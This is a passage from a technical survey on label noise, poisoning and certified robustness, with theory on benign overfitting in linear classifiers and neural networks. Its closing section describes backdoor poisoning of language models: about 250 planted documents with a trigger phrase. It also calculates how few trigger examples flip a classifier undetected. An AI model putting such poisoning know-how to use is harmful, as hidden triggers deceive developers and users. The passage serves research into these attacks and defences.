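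Certificates based on votes ignore how the individual classifiers work, so they usually understate the robustness of a prediction. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact certificate for wide networks. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to training a kernel machine whose similarity measure is the neural tangent kernel. With a suitable loss, this machine is a soft-margin classifier, which is trained to have a wide margin but allows some violations. Finding the worst set of label flips for it is a mixed-integer optimisation problem. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that solving this problem is practical only for a few hundred training examples. Sabanayagam and colleagues also certify a whole test set against a single set of flips, which fits an adversary who cannot choose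 new flips for each input.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues make the exact calculation feasible for much larger datasets. A soft-margin classifier has a parameter C that limits the weight of each training example. They prove that if C is small enough, every example has weight exactly C, whatever the labels are. To compute the score for a new input, we can then multiply each example's recorded label by its similarity to the input, add up the results, and multiply the sum by C. Sorting the examples' contributions gives the exact number of label flips needed to change the prediction.

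On CIFAR-10, this method still certified some correct predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi's evaluation certified none beyond 500. The method avoids the large calculation by giving every example the same weight, but the resulting classifier is the kernel version of the averaging classifier and need not fit the training labels exactly.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method for kernel regression includes interpolating classifiers as the limiting case without regularisation, where its coefficients have the same form as c above. The method requires the full table of similarities between training inputs, which has 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10, so they applied it to a whole training set at once only for the task of telling ones from sevens.

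For larger datasets, the method splits the training data, counts the flips that would change each classifier's vote, and finds the fewest flips that would overturn the majority. With strong regularisation on CIFAR-10, splitting the data into ten parts gave a median of 219 certified flips among correctly classified images, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. With weak regularisation, more parts helped. Splitting the data is therefore not always an advantage, even though it doubles the number of flips in the standard example.

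All these certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has u units, its output may differ from the kernel machine's by an amount of order (log u)/√u. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, on top of features learned without labels, so they provide little evidence about the robustness of a deep network trained from scratch.

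### Small changes to the input of a linear classifier

An adversary who cannot change the training labels may still be able to alter a new input slightly. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that reverses a prediction moves the input straight to the decision boundary. In the standard example, the average distance to the boundary is 2.6 with clean labels and 2.0 with ten labels flipped at random. It would be 5.5 if the weights pointed exactly along μ.

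The adversarial error is the probability that some change of length at most ε leads to a wrong prediction. For Gaussian noise it is

Φ(ε − w·μ/‖w‖).

With ε = 1, the adversarial error of the minimum-norm classifier is 5% with clean labels and 16% with ten random flips. It is 12% for the averaging classifier with the same ten flips, and would be about four in a million for a classifier with weights along μ. Wrong labels make the minimum-norm classifier more vulnerable, but much of the vulnerability comes from having only 100 examples to find the signal in 10,000 dimensions.

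### Why interpolating random flips can force vulnerability

Other results apply to any classifier, linear or not, that fits randomly flipped labels. If a new input lies within ε of a training example of its own class that has a wrong label, moving it onto that example produces a wrong prediction. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) turns this observation into a theorem for data concentrated in a limited number of small balls, each containing a single class. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removes the assumption about the balls.

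Their theorem applies to any bounded, closed region with probability mass P. Let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. If labels are flipped at random at rate η and

n ≥ (8N/(Pη)) log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the recorded labels has an adversarial error of at least P/4.

The proof uses balls that each contain a reasonable share of the probability mass. The probability that a ball with mass of order P/N contains no flipped example is about (1 − ηP/N)ⁿ, up to constants. For large n, this is so small that all the balls probably contain a flipped example. Any two points in a ball of radius ε/2 are at most ε apart, so every input of the right class in the ball is vulnerable.

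The theorem requires a large sample in all but the lowest dimensions. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1 in each coordinate, the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, a tenth of the labels are wrong and δ = 0.05. The required sample is about 4,800 in one dimension and 850,000 in three. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that a change of 0.2 per pixel would require about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. Counting cubes with sides of 0.2 gives a covering number of about 10⁵⁴⁸, which would still require far more examples than anyone could collect.

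No theorem could avoid this growth without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal give an example with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where a classifier can fit 1.01ᵖ noisy labels and still have an adversarial error that tends to zero as the dimension p grows. It can do so by making wrong predictions only very close to the mislabeled training examples.

In the standard example, the nearest mislabelled examples are also much too far away for the theorem to apply. With ten wrong labels, a typical input moved straight towards a mislabelled example reaches the boundary after a distance of about 22, while the shortest distance to the boundary is 2.0. The linear classifier is vulnerable because small changes in many coordinates add up, an effect the theorem does not cover.

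### Experiments with flipped labels and altered images

Neural networks become vulnerable with far less data than the theorem requires. Sanyal and colleagues took one handwritten zero and one handwritten one and added random noise to them to make 4,000 training images. They flipped some of the labels, trained a network to fit all the labels, and then searched for small changes to the inputs that made it misclassify them. At the highest noise level, the test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates, while the adversarial error rose sharply. With little noise in the images, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both errors remained low.

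Most of the altered images that the network misclassified lay close to mislabelled training examples in its internal representation, as the theory predicts. The network learned the correct labels before the wrong ones. After 20 training steps, it separated the two classes well and had few vulnerable inputs. After 160 steps, it had fitted the wrong labels and had many more vulnerable inputs.

Sanyal and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which alters each training input before every update to make it as hard as possible to classify. They gave 15% of the full MNIST training set random labels. An ordinary network fitted every label, whereas the adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were randomised. But several thousand of the randomised labels must have been wrong, so adversarial training still fitted most of the errors. It can also fail to fit unusual examples with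 correct labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 95.3% with ordinary training to 81.6% with the strongest alterations tested.

Paleka and Sanyal point out that the vulnerability in such experiments grows too fast for their theorem to explain. If the vulnerability arose because mislabelled examples covered the space, the results for one network on CIFAR-10 would imply that the images had fewer than two dimensions. They suggest that networks spread the effect of a wrong label more widely than necessary, especially in directions where the training data do not vary. They illustrate this with an artificial family of classifiers but only conjecture it for neural networks.

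### Which flips make altered inputs more dangerous

Choosing which labels to flip matters greatly for a single prediction, but less for vulnerability to slightly altered inputs. Paleka and Sanyal compare random flips with an adversary who may insert mislabelled examples at any location. Random flips guarantee at least half the adversarial error that the adversary can guarantee, provided that they get a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, the test-time changes may be twice as large, and the adversary can make a constant share of inputs vulnerable. With enough data, random flips land near most of the places an adversary would choose, and doubling the permitted change makes up for the remaining distance.

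Human labeling mistakes can harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, of which about 9% were wrong for CIFAR-10 and about 40% for CIFAR-100. On both datasets, random flips at the same rates led to higher adversarial error than the human mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

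They argue that this happens because people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them. In support, they found that the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had above-average memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of its training set. Comparing human mistakes with random flips does not isolate this cause, because human mistakes also favour particular pairs of similar classes, while the random flips did not.

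### More data can increase the damage

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, calculated how adversarial error depends on sample size for regression in a fixed number of dimensions. Their inputs fill a p-dimensional cube fairly evenly, and each label is a smooth function of the input plus Gaussian noise. They measure adversarial error as the worst squared error within a distance ε of a new input, and ask how low any method can keep it for every function of a given smoothness β.

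Without the requirement to interpolate, the best achievable error is of the order of

ε^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + p)).

The first term comes from the change in the input and the second from the limited data. A method that must fit every label exactly has an extra term. For small ε, this term is on the order of nεᵖ, which is roughly the expected number of training examples within reach of the new input. Once this number is no longer small, the error stops converging to zero. When the number exceeds a multiple of log n, the extra term grows like log(nεᵖ), because the adversary can pick the noisiest of the many training labels within reach. At a fixed ε, adding data then makes an interpolating method worse, until it does worse than a model that always predicts zero.

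Stopping slightly short of an exact fit does not help much. Peng and Yang show that the damage disappears if the method is allowed to miss each label by a large enough multiple of √log n. But the largest of n Gaussian label errors is also of order √log n, so a method allowed to miss by that much need not fit the noise at all.

One simulation used 80 training examples in one dimension, spread over an interval of length 4. With ε = 0.05, about two training examples lay within ε of each new input. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions.

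| Method | No change to the input | Changes up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, not interpolating | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial with infinite weight at distance zero | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |

The second method is one of the local rules whose narrow spikes do almost no damage on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can alter an input slightly so that it falls in a spike. These results are for squared error with Gaussian noise, so the rates do not apply directly to flipped labels and wrong predictions.

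### Adversarial training that fits wrong labels harmlessly

In high dimensions, a classifier can fit wrong labels and still withstand small changes to its inputs. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved this for the two-cluster model under assumptions close to those of Chatterji and Long. They train a linear classifier by gradient descent on inputs that an adversary has moved by up to ε in the most harmful direction. For changes measured by ordinary length, the loss on each example becomes

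exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖),

so the training penalises long weight vectors. The training data must be separable even after these changes. With enough training, the adversarial error on noisy labels is at most

η + exp(−c((‖μ‖² − 4ε‖μ‖)/((c′ + ε)√p) − ε)²)

for some constants c and c′, as long as the expression inside the square is positive. If n and ε are fixed and ‖μ‖ grows faster than p^(1/4), but slowly enough to satisfy the other assumptions, the bound tends to η. The classifier then fits all the wrong labels, yet its adversarial error on clean labels tends to zero.

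Paleka and Sanyal's theorem does not rule this out, because the mislabelled examples are too far apart to cover the space. In their simulations, Chen and colleagues used 50 training examples, flipped 10% of the labels and allowed changes of length 0.1. The training error was zero throughout. The adversarial error fell towards the 10% noise rate as p grew when ‖μ‖ was p^0.3 or p^0.4, but when ‖μ‖ was p^0.2 it fell at first and then rose.

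Adversarial training may not be essential for this result. The formula for the minimum-norm classifier shows that its adversarial error also tends to zero when w·μ/‖w‖ grows without limit and ε stays fixed. But the length of the inputs grows like √p, so a fixed ε is a shrinking fraction of it. Changes that are a fixed percentage of the input's length are a harder test. No linear classifier can withstand typical changes longer than ‖μ‖, and the assumption that p is at least a constant times n‖μ‖² keeps ‖μ‖ below a multiple of √(p/n). With 100 training examples, ‖μ‖ is therefore at most a tenth of the input's length, up to a constant factor.

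## Testing whether the results carry over to neural networks

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so no formula like the one for the minimum-norm classifier gives the effect of a flipped label. The closest results concern networks with two layers. Each of u neurons computes a weighted sum wⱼ·x of the input and passes it through an activation function φ. The output adds up the results:

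f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aᵤφ(wᵤ·x).

The coefficients aⱼ are fixed, and on average half are positive and half are negative. Training changes only the weights wⱼ. The most common activation function, the ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant b instead.

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, extended Chatterji and Long's theorem to such networks. George, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, studied hinge loss, for which the original argument fails. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) greatly reduced the number of input dimensions the proofs need.

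| Work | Activation and loss | Dimensions needed | How the proof limits wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | Smoothed leaky ReLU, logistic loss | At least Cn² log(n/δ) and Cn‖μ‖² | Keeps the pulls of all examples within a constant factor of one another |
| George and colleagues | ReLU, hinge loss | At least Cn² log(n/δ) for benign overfitting | Counts the training updates from right and wrong labels |
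| *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* | Leaky ReLU, mainly hinge loss | At least Cn | Uses the singular values of the noise |

### Extending the loss-ratio argument

Frei and colleagues use the two-cluster model with Chatterji and Long's assumptions, including an adversary who commits in advance to a small rate of wrong labels. They also require the noise to have a strongly log-concave density, as Gaussian noise does and yes-or-no attributes do not. If the initial weights and the training steps are small enough, gradient descent fits every recorded label, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ the clean-label error is at most

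2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)).

The number of neurons does not matter.

In a linear classifier, the gradient of the output on example i with respect to the weights is xᵢ. In the network, the gradient with respect to each neuron's weights is xᵢ scaled by an amount that depends on the slope of the activation function at that neuron. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore xᵢ·xₖ times an average of products of slopes. For a leaky ReLU, whose slope lies between b and 1, this average lies between b² and 1, so the gradients of different examples are nearly orthogonal whenever the inputs are. Training on an example then mostly lowers that example's own loss, as in the linear case, and a mislabelled example cannot come to dominate training.

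The leak b makes the constants worse than in the linear proof. The strongest pull is at most 16c₁²/b² times the weakest, compared with 4c₁² in the linear case. With b = 0.1, this limit is 400 times higher than the linear one, and the guaranteed exponent in the error bound, which shrinks with b⁴, falls by a factor of 10,000. For an ordinary ReLU, b is zero and the argument fails, although George and colleagues report that Xu and Gu (2023) proved a similar result for ReLU networks with the logistic loss.

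Unlike Chatterji and Long's bound, the bound Frei and colleagues prove has the factor n in the exponent. They obtain this factor in the way described earlier for linear classifiers.

The proof also seems to cover an adversary who sees the sample first, for the same reason as in the linear case, although Frei and colleagues do not state this.

The guarantee is no easier to apply than the linear one. The standard example has too few dimensions to satisfy its assumptions, even if C is 1. The theorem also requires a very long training run. With n = 100, p = 10,000, ‖μ‖² = 30 and all constants set to 1, it guarantees that the network fits every label only after about 90 billion steps.

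It is also unclear how much the network's nonlinearity matters. The weights move far from their initial values, so the theorem does not reduce to a result about the kernel machines that describe infinitely wide networks. But the best classifier for two symmetric clusters is linear, and George and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Frei and others that a leaky ReLU network can end up equivalent to a linear classifier on such data. This holds when the inputs are close enough to orthogonal and the weights satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Gradient descent with the logistic loss leads towards such weights, though their margin need not be the widest possible.

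### Three outcomes with the hinge loss

The hinge loss is zero once an example scores at least 1 on the side of its label. The example then stops contributing to the weight updates while others continue, so the ratio between two examples' contributions has no upper limit. George and colleagues therefore count contributions instead of comparing their sizes.

The data model makes the weight updates easy to count. Every input has length 1 and consists of a signal part and a noise part at right angles to it. The squared length of the signal part is γ for every input. A fixed number of labels, m, are wrong, half in each class. As long as an example has positive loss and activates a neuron, each training step adds a fixed multiple of the example's input to that neuron's weights or subtracts it from them. The proof shows that the total number of these updates after the early phase is finite, and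 it bounds the numbers from correctly labelled and mislabelled examples separately. Training therefore ends after finitely many steps, when every example either has zero loss or activates no neuron.

What happens to the wrong labels depends on γ. In the table, c and C are constants that can differ from row to row.

| Signal share γ | Wrong labels at the end of training | Clean-label error |
|---|---|---|
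| Below c/√(np) | Fitted | At least 1/8 |
| From C√(log(n/δ)/p) to c/n | Fitted | At most exp(−cpγ²) |
| From c/n to c/m | Not fitted | At most exp(−cpγ²) |

These boundaries match those for linear classifiers. In the two-cluster model, the signal share is about ‖μ‖²/p. Setting it to 1/√(np) gives ‖μ‖ = (p/n)^(1/4), the threshold for benign overfitting that Hashimoto and colleagues found. Setting it to 1/n gives r = 1, the point at which a stronger signal stops helping a linear classifier that must fit a fixed share of wrong labels. The standard example has a signal share of 0.003, between 1/√(np) = 0.001 and 1/n = 0.01. However, if the constants are 1, the range in which George and colleagues prove benign overfitting is empty for this example, because its lower limit, √(log(n/δ)/p), is 0.028 for δ = 0.05, which is above the upper limit of 1/n.

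A ReLU network can leave wrong labels unfitted because a neuron that outputs zero for an example receives no update from it. Suppose a neuron has a positive coefficient in the output, and an example of class −1 has the recorded label +1. At each early training step, this example raises the neuron's weighted sum for itself by 1, in units of the step size. The correctly labelled examples of class +1, about n/2 of them, each lower that sum by γ. The neuron stays active on the mislabelled example only if γn/2 is below about 1. In the standard example γn/2 is 0.15, so the neuron stays active and the network can fit the wrong label.

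With a stronger signal, every neuron that could produce the mislabelled example's recorded label stops responding to that example. During training, the neurons with the opposite sign also stop responding to it, so the network's output for it settles at zero, with a loss of exactly 1. A linear classifier with enough dimensions would have fitted the label and incurred the error term m/p. In this model, the examples with zero output at the end of training are exactly the mislabelled ones, so they would be easy to find. In real data, unusual examples with correct labels might also have zero output.

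The harmful outcome occurs because the signal is too weak to find, and has little to do with wrong labels. The theorem holds for any number of wrong labels, including none, even though the sign of the signal part would classify every input correctly. The proof uses an identity that connects two-layer ReLU networks with linear classifiers. Since φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x, whose weights are the signed sum of the neurons' weights. If this linear function puts x in the wrong class, the network must misclassify x or −x. Both are equally likely as new examples, so the network's error is at least half that of the linear classifier. The same bound holds in the two-cluster model with symmetric noise, and for leaky ReLUs.

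### Fewer dimensions, but still more than examples

The requirement of n² log(n/δ) dimensions comes from adding the overlaps between noise vectors as though they all had the same sign. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* avoids this by using the singular values of the noise, which measure the combined effect of all the overlaps. As calculated earlier, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix for pure noise is about (√p − √n)². With 100 examples in 400 dimensions it is about 100, so a linear classifier can fit any labelling with a weight vector no longer than 1. A number of dimensions proportional to n is therefore enough to fit wrong labels with a weight vector of moderate length. The result covers any training method that approximately maximises the margin, so the proof does not have to follow gradient descent step by step.

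This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' lower bound for linear classifiers, which is tiny if p is a large multiple of the number of wrong labels.

The more serious restriction is that the training data must be linearly separable even with the wrong labels included. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, and MNIST has 60,000 with 784, so the input dimension p is far below the number of examples n in both. A network with millions of parameters can fit random labels on such data, but a linear classifier normally cannot. Frei and colleagues describe it as an open question when overfitting is benign if n is larger than p but smaller than the number of network parameters.

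Theorists have begun to study attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each token, or piece of the input. In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen and colleagues (2024) proved that a single attention unit can fit noisy labels after two steps of gradient descent and still classify new inputs almost optimally. The result requires the vectors for the signal tokens to be long enough relative to those for the noise tokens. A language model stacks many such units and trains for far longer, so the theorem is only a starting point for understanding how noisy labels affect one.

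### Drawing a network at random from all that fit

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study a network drawn uniformly at random from all ReLU networks that have D layers of W neurons, have weights between −M and M, and give every training example its recorded label. Their theorems require neither near-orthogonality nor a particular training algorithm, and they allow an adversary to change any m labels after seeing all the inputs.

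The main assumption is that a much smaller network, with d layers of w neurons, gives every input its true class by a clear margin. The inputs must also be spread out along at least one coordinate, so that no two are likely to coincide there. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clean-label error of the random network is then at most

C₀((wD + m)W log q + log(1/δ))/n,

where C₀ depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. In general, log q is proportional to d up to logarithmic factors, so the bound is of order W(wD + m)d/n.

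The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. A network with a clean-label error above t gets all n − m unaltered labels right with probability at most (1 − t)^(n−m), which shrinks exponentially with n. Because the adversary can pick any m labels to alter, the proof multiplies this bound by the number of possible sets of m labels. Networks that fit the data but predict badly therefore occupy a very small volume on average.

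The argument also requires the volume of all networks that fit the data to be larger than the volume of those that predict badly. To show this, Madhow and Wang start from one small network that fits the data and embed it in the large one in many different ways, which they call deep lifts. Some neurons of the large network copy the small one. The others have strongly negative constants, called biases, and receive almost no input from the copies, so they always output zero. Their outgoing weights have no effect, so they can take any value between −M and M. Most of the large network's weights are free to vary in this way, so the lifts occupy a substantial volume. If n is large enough, this volume is far larger than that of the networks that predict badly.

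In earlier work on this approach, which Madhow and Wang credit to Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), weights could take only a limited set of values. With continuous weights, the set of weights that exactly copy the small network would have zero volume, so the copied weights must be free to vary slightly. The small network must therefore be stable under small changes in its weights. Such changes can grow from layer to layer, which is why the bound depends on the depth d. This dependence is much weaker for some deep but stable networks.

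### The memorisation gadget and the cost of a wrong label

The small network that explains the clean data does not fit the m altered labels, so Madhow and Wang add a memorisation gadget to it. For each wrong label, the gadget produces a narrow bump around that example's value on one coordinate z. If the value lies between a and a + ε, the bump is

φ(z − a + ε) − φ(z − a) − φ(z − a − ε) + φ(z − a − 2ε).

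This function rises from zero to ε, stays flat between a and a + ε, and returns to zero at a + 2ε. Multiplying it by the right constant changes the network's output at the mislabelled example to match the recorded label. If ε is small enough, the function is zero at every other training example.

Each bump takes four neurons in one layer. The gadget spreads the bumps over the layers and carries a running total forward, so with s outputs it adds 2 + 2s + 4⌈m/D⌉ neurons to each layer, where ⌈m/D⌉ is m/D rounded up. The large network must be wide enough to hold both the gadget and the original small network.

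Counting restricted weights shows how much each wrong label raises the error bound. Hiding a network of width w′ in one of width W restricts about w′W weights per layer, because each copied neuron needs specific incoming weights and almost zero outgoing weights to the inactive neurons. Each wrong label requires four extra neurons in one layer, which restricts about 4W more weights and adds about 4W(log q)/n to the bound. For the same reason, the bound grows with the width of the fitted network even if the small network stays the same. For clean labels this growth is fairly mild, since the bound is proportional to wWD while the large network has about W²D weights.

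The numbers are discouraging for realistic sizes. Suppose a network with ten layers of 100 neurons is trained on a million examples, ten of which have wrong labels. If δ = 0.05 and the inputs and outputs are of about unit size, the theorem requires weights of up to about 10¹⁴ to make the bumps narrow enough. This makes log q at least 33, and the ten wrong labels add about 12 percentage points to the bound, although they are only 0.001% of the data.

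The gadget itself would do almost no damage, since in this example its ten bumps together would affect fewer than one new input in a trillion. Like the local rules with narrow spikes, the small network with the gadget fits every wrong label and is right almost everywhere else. The bound is much larger than this damage because it measures how many weights one has to restrict to describe the wrong labels. Madhow and Wang also use the gadget for correct labels that the small network gets wrong, for example near a sharp boundary between classes, and each of these labels requires restricting as many weights as a wrong label does.

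If a fixed share η of labels is wrong and the depth grows in proportion to the sample size n, the bound is of order Wη, where W is the width, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the small network. This resembles tempered overfitting, but for a width of 100 the bound is uninformative once 1% of the labels are wrong. The resemblance also holds only for a suitable range of sample sizes, because the logarithms eventually make the bound grow with n.

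In the ResNet experiments of Wen and colleagues, wrong labels harmed wider networks less. An upper bound on the harm can grow with width even when the harm itself does not. The training method is one possible reason for the difference between the bound and the experiments. Madhow and Wang cite Peleg and Hein (2024), who found settings where extra width helped networks trained by stochastic gradient descent but not networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data.

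Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their sampling rule isn't feasible to implement. The obvious way would be to generate random networks until one fits. If each of n binary labels matched by chance, this would take around 2ⁿ attempts, or 10³⁰ for 100 examples. They study the rule because it isn't biased towards simple networks, so any tendency to generalise must come from the architecture.

They also extend the bound to a rule that is closer to actual training because it favours networks with a low loss. It draws each fitting network with a probability proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the average cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to several classes) and β sets how strongly the rule favours low loss. With s classes, a network that fits every label has a loss of at most log s, so this weighting can raise the probability of a bad draw by a factor of at most s^β. The rule still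 requires the network to fit every label, and they do not prove that gradient descent behaves like it.

### Stopping before the network fits the wrong labels

Training can stop before the network fits every label. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2020) assumes that the inputs form clusters and that a constant share of the labels is wrong. It proves that gradient descent first fits the correct labels, while the weights are still close to their starting values. The network can fit the wrong labels only if the weights move much farther, which takes many more steps.

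A linear calculation shows when this separation occurs. With squared loss and small steps from zero, gradient descent fits the part of the labels that follows the true classes 1 + r times as fast as the rest. To leading order, the first step already puts a mislabelled example on the side of its wrong label unless

r(1 − 2η) > 1.

In the standard example with ten wrong labels, the left side is only 0.24. The classifier gives every example the sign of its recorded label almost immediately, so early stopping cannot prevent it from fitting the wrong labels. Early stopping can only reduce their influence, by keeping the classifier near the averaging classifier.

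With 1,000 dimensions instead of 10,000, r is 3 and the left side is 2.4. The classifier then assigns the mislabelled examples to their true class until it has learned about 85% of the signal it will eventually learn. By that point it has gone only 38% of the way towards fitting the rest of the labels. Early stopping therefore helps little when the examples of a class are nearly orthogonal, and most when they have much in common. At roughly this level of similarity, George and colleagues' networks also begin to leave wrong labels unfitted without any early stopping.

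Trained networks can tolerate far more random errors than the theorems allow. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to the MNIST training data for every correctly labelled one, and the networks still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about 11% of the labels for a given digit are correct, and each wrong digit accounts for about 10%. The correct label is therefore still the most common, and a network can find it by averaging over enough examples. Because the network can predict well here without fitting the random labels, this is evidence about averaging rather than interpolation.

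### Planted triggers in language models

For random flips, the damage depends mainly on the share of wrong labels, so adding clean data dilutes it. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested another kind of corruption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that contained a small number of planted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

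The planted documents contained a rare trigger phrase that hardly occurs in the clean data, so nothing in that data contradicts what the model learns about the phrase. Flipped labels are different because correct labels on similar inputs contradict them.

The minimum-norm classifier shows the same contrast. Suppose an adversary adds k examples of class −1 with the label +1, and that each contains the same trigger, a vector t at right angles to μ. To leading order, adding t to a new input of class −1 reverses its prediction more often than not if

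k‖t‖²/p > w·μ.

In the standard example, w·μ is 0.23. If ‖t‖² is 1,000, which is a tenth of the squared length of an input, three planted examples are enough. Adding clean data raises w·μ, but never above 1, so as long as p stays much larger than n, the adversary needs at most about ten planted examples. Inputs without the trigger are barely affected, so the error on an ordinary test set would give little sign of the attack.
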